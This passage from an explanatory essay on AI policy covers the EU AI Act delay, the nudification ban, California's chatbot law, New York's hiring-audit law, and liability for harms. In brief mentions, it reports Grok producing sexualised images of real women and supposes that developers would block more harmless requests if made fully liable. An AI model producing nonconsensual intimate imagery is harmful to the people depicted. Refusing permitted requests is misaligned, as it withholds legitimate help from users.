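The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Omnibus, published in the EU's official journal on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), moved them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and public benefits. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A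 benefits office that buys a high-risk system in 2027 could therefore use it for about three years before the duties applied.

Late technical standards are one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest. A system that meets the standards counts as complying with the Act, so if they require only general tests, providers will have little legal reason to test in context as well.

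Critics dislike the postponement for opposite reasons. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the EU postponed them without fixing them. EDRi objects that the amendments weaken or complicate several safeguards, including those for real-world testing.

### Laws that in effect require filters

The EU postponed its testing rules but introduced a filtering rule within five months. After the Grok episode, lawmakers made a ban on "nudification" a condition of the deal, according to The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*. The ban covers systems built to make sexual images of children, or intimate images of real people without their consent. It also covers any other system that foreseeably produces such images and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.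 The European Parliament and Council list refusal training, prompt guardrails and content filtering as examples of such safeguards.

Under this rule, a provider's safeguards, including any filter, must match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the risk in the specific system. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that people report. Product features also count, so the same model could comply in one app but not in another. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making such material, so it may use a poorly protected system for lawful work.

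Because a model cannot detect whether someone has consented, the rule also requires providers of systems meant to make intimate images to supply a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the person depicted. But the part of the ban that covers adults applies only to realistic images of intimate parts or sexual activity. It probably doesn't cover many of the pictures of women in minimal clothing that Grok made last winter.

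American federal law applies later, after an image has been posted. Since May 2026 the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required online platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, so a victim has to find the image before requesting its removal.

California's SB 243 puts its duty on the company that runs the service. Under the text in ETO AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, an operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the operator has a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims reads "operator" to include any organisation that deploys such a chatbot, and advises those that use another company's product to require compliance in their contracts. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the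 New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, individuals can sue for at least $1,000.

The law requires some evidence from real use, but legislators weakened that requirement before the bill passed. An earlier version of the California bill would have required operators to undergo regular independent audits and report how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. Later amendments replaced the audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some of its supporters. Under the final text in LegiScan's *CA SB243*, operators will report how many crisis referrals they issued and describe their protocols.

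A count of referrals is a poor measure of safety. Suppose two services each have 10,000 users who express suicidal thoughts in a year, and one detects 9,000 of them while the other detects 3,000. The worse service will report fewer referrals, so fewer of its users will seem to have been in danger. The count also doesn't measure what happened after a referral. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT repeatedly told Adam Raine to seek help before he died.

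California went beyond filtering in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed child-protection bills that include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). A time limit can restrain compulsive use even when a filter would flag none of the messages.

### Do companies carry out the audits?

New York City's hiring law is the best-studied example of a mandatory audit requirement. Employers that use software to screen candidates must have it independently audited every year for racial and gender bias, publish the results and tell applicants about the software. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants.

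Fewer than 5 per cent of the employers had published an audit, but nobody can calculate the compliance rate from this. The law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer that hasn't published an audit may be breaking the law, or may have concluded that the law doesn't cover it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

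Almost all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, meaning that the software selected each group more than four-fifths as often as the most-selected group. American employment lawyers often treat a lower ratio as a warning sign. These results may reflect fair software, but employers with worse results had a reason to decide that the law did not apply to them.

Official enforcement added little. The New York State Comptroller (2025) reported in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* that the city's agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one breach. State auditors found at least 17 possible breaches at the same companies.

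Even a completed audit may contain little evidence from the employer that commissioned it. The city's rules let some employers rely on data pooled from other employers that use the same software, so an audit could miss a problem in how the software treats one company's applicants.

The EU rules share part of this weakness. A provider can decide that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk and so avoid the main duties. The provider must still record its reasons and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the assessment. This gives inspectors a starting point that New York's inspectors lacked, but it helps only if they use it.

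### Who should pay for the harm

Duties to filter or test work better if someone is held liable for breaking them. Narayanan and Kapoor think people like to treat safety as a property of the model partly because it makes liability look simple. In *AI safety is not a model property*, they call responsibility for misuse "extremely messy" when no technical fix is available.

The principle of the *least cost avoider* places liability on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. In an invented example, a developer could build a good response to suicidal messages for $2 million and share it among 1,000 services. Building a separate response for each service would cost $50,000 apiece, or $50 million in total, so under this principle the developer should bear the duty. For the savings exemption, the duty should fall on the benefits office, because it could add an instruction to its chatbot for $1,000,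 while the developer might spend $20,000 studying one city's rules.

There is also a moral argument, made by Narayanan and Kapoor, that developers should bear some of the costs of harmful uses because they profit from the beneficial ones. And a small charity could rarely afford to compensate someone its chatbot had injured.

Developers can answer that they do not choose how their systems are used. If they had to pay for every misuse, they would probably block more harmless requests or stop releasing models for download. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a European non-profit, argued during the debate on the intimate-image ban that providers and deployers who take proper precautions should not be liable when someone else misuses their systems. The final text largely follows that approach, because a provider of a general image tool breaks the ban only if its safeguards fall short.

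Putting all the liability on deployers would be no better. They choose how the system is used and can stop using it, but they cannot guard against a failure that the developer knows about and keeps to itself. It would be fairer to base liability on what each organisation knew or could easily have found out. The developer would be liable for known faults it did not disclose, and the deployer for complaints it ignored.

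As a first step, Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. They wrote in 2024 that the law had no tool to make developers pay for harmful uses. The EU ban and California's right to sue now address two kinds of harm, but neither would help the victim of a phishing email or the claimant who lost her rent supplement.

In her case the cheapest prevention is probably the phone call. If 1.5 per cent of closures are wrongful, each wrongful closure costs a household $2,000, and a call would prevent that loss, then it is worth spending up to $30 on a call before every closure. If the office had to repay what it wrongly stopped, it would have a reason to make those calls, and nobody would need to establish whether the chatbot was at fault.
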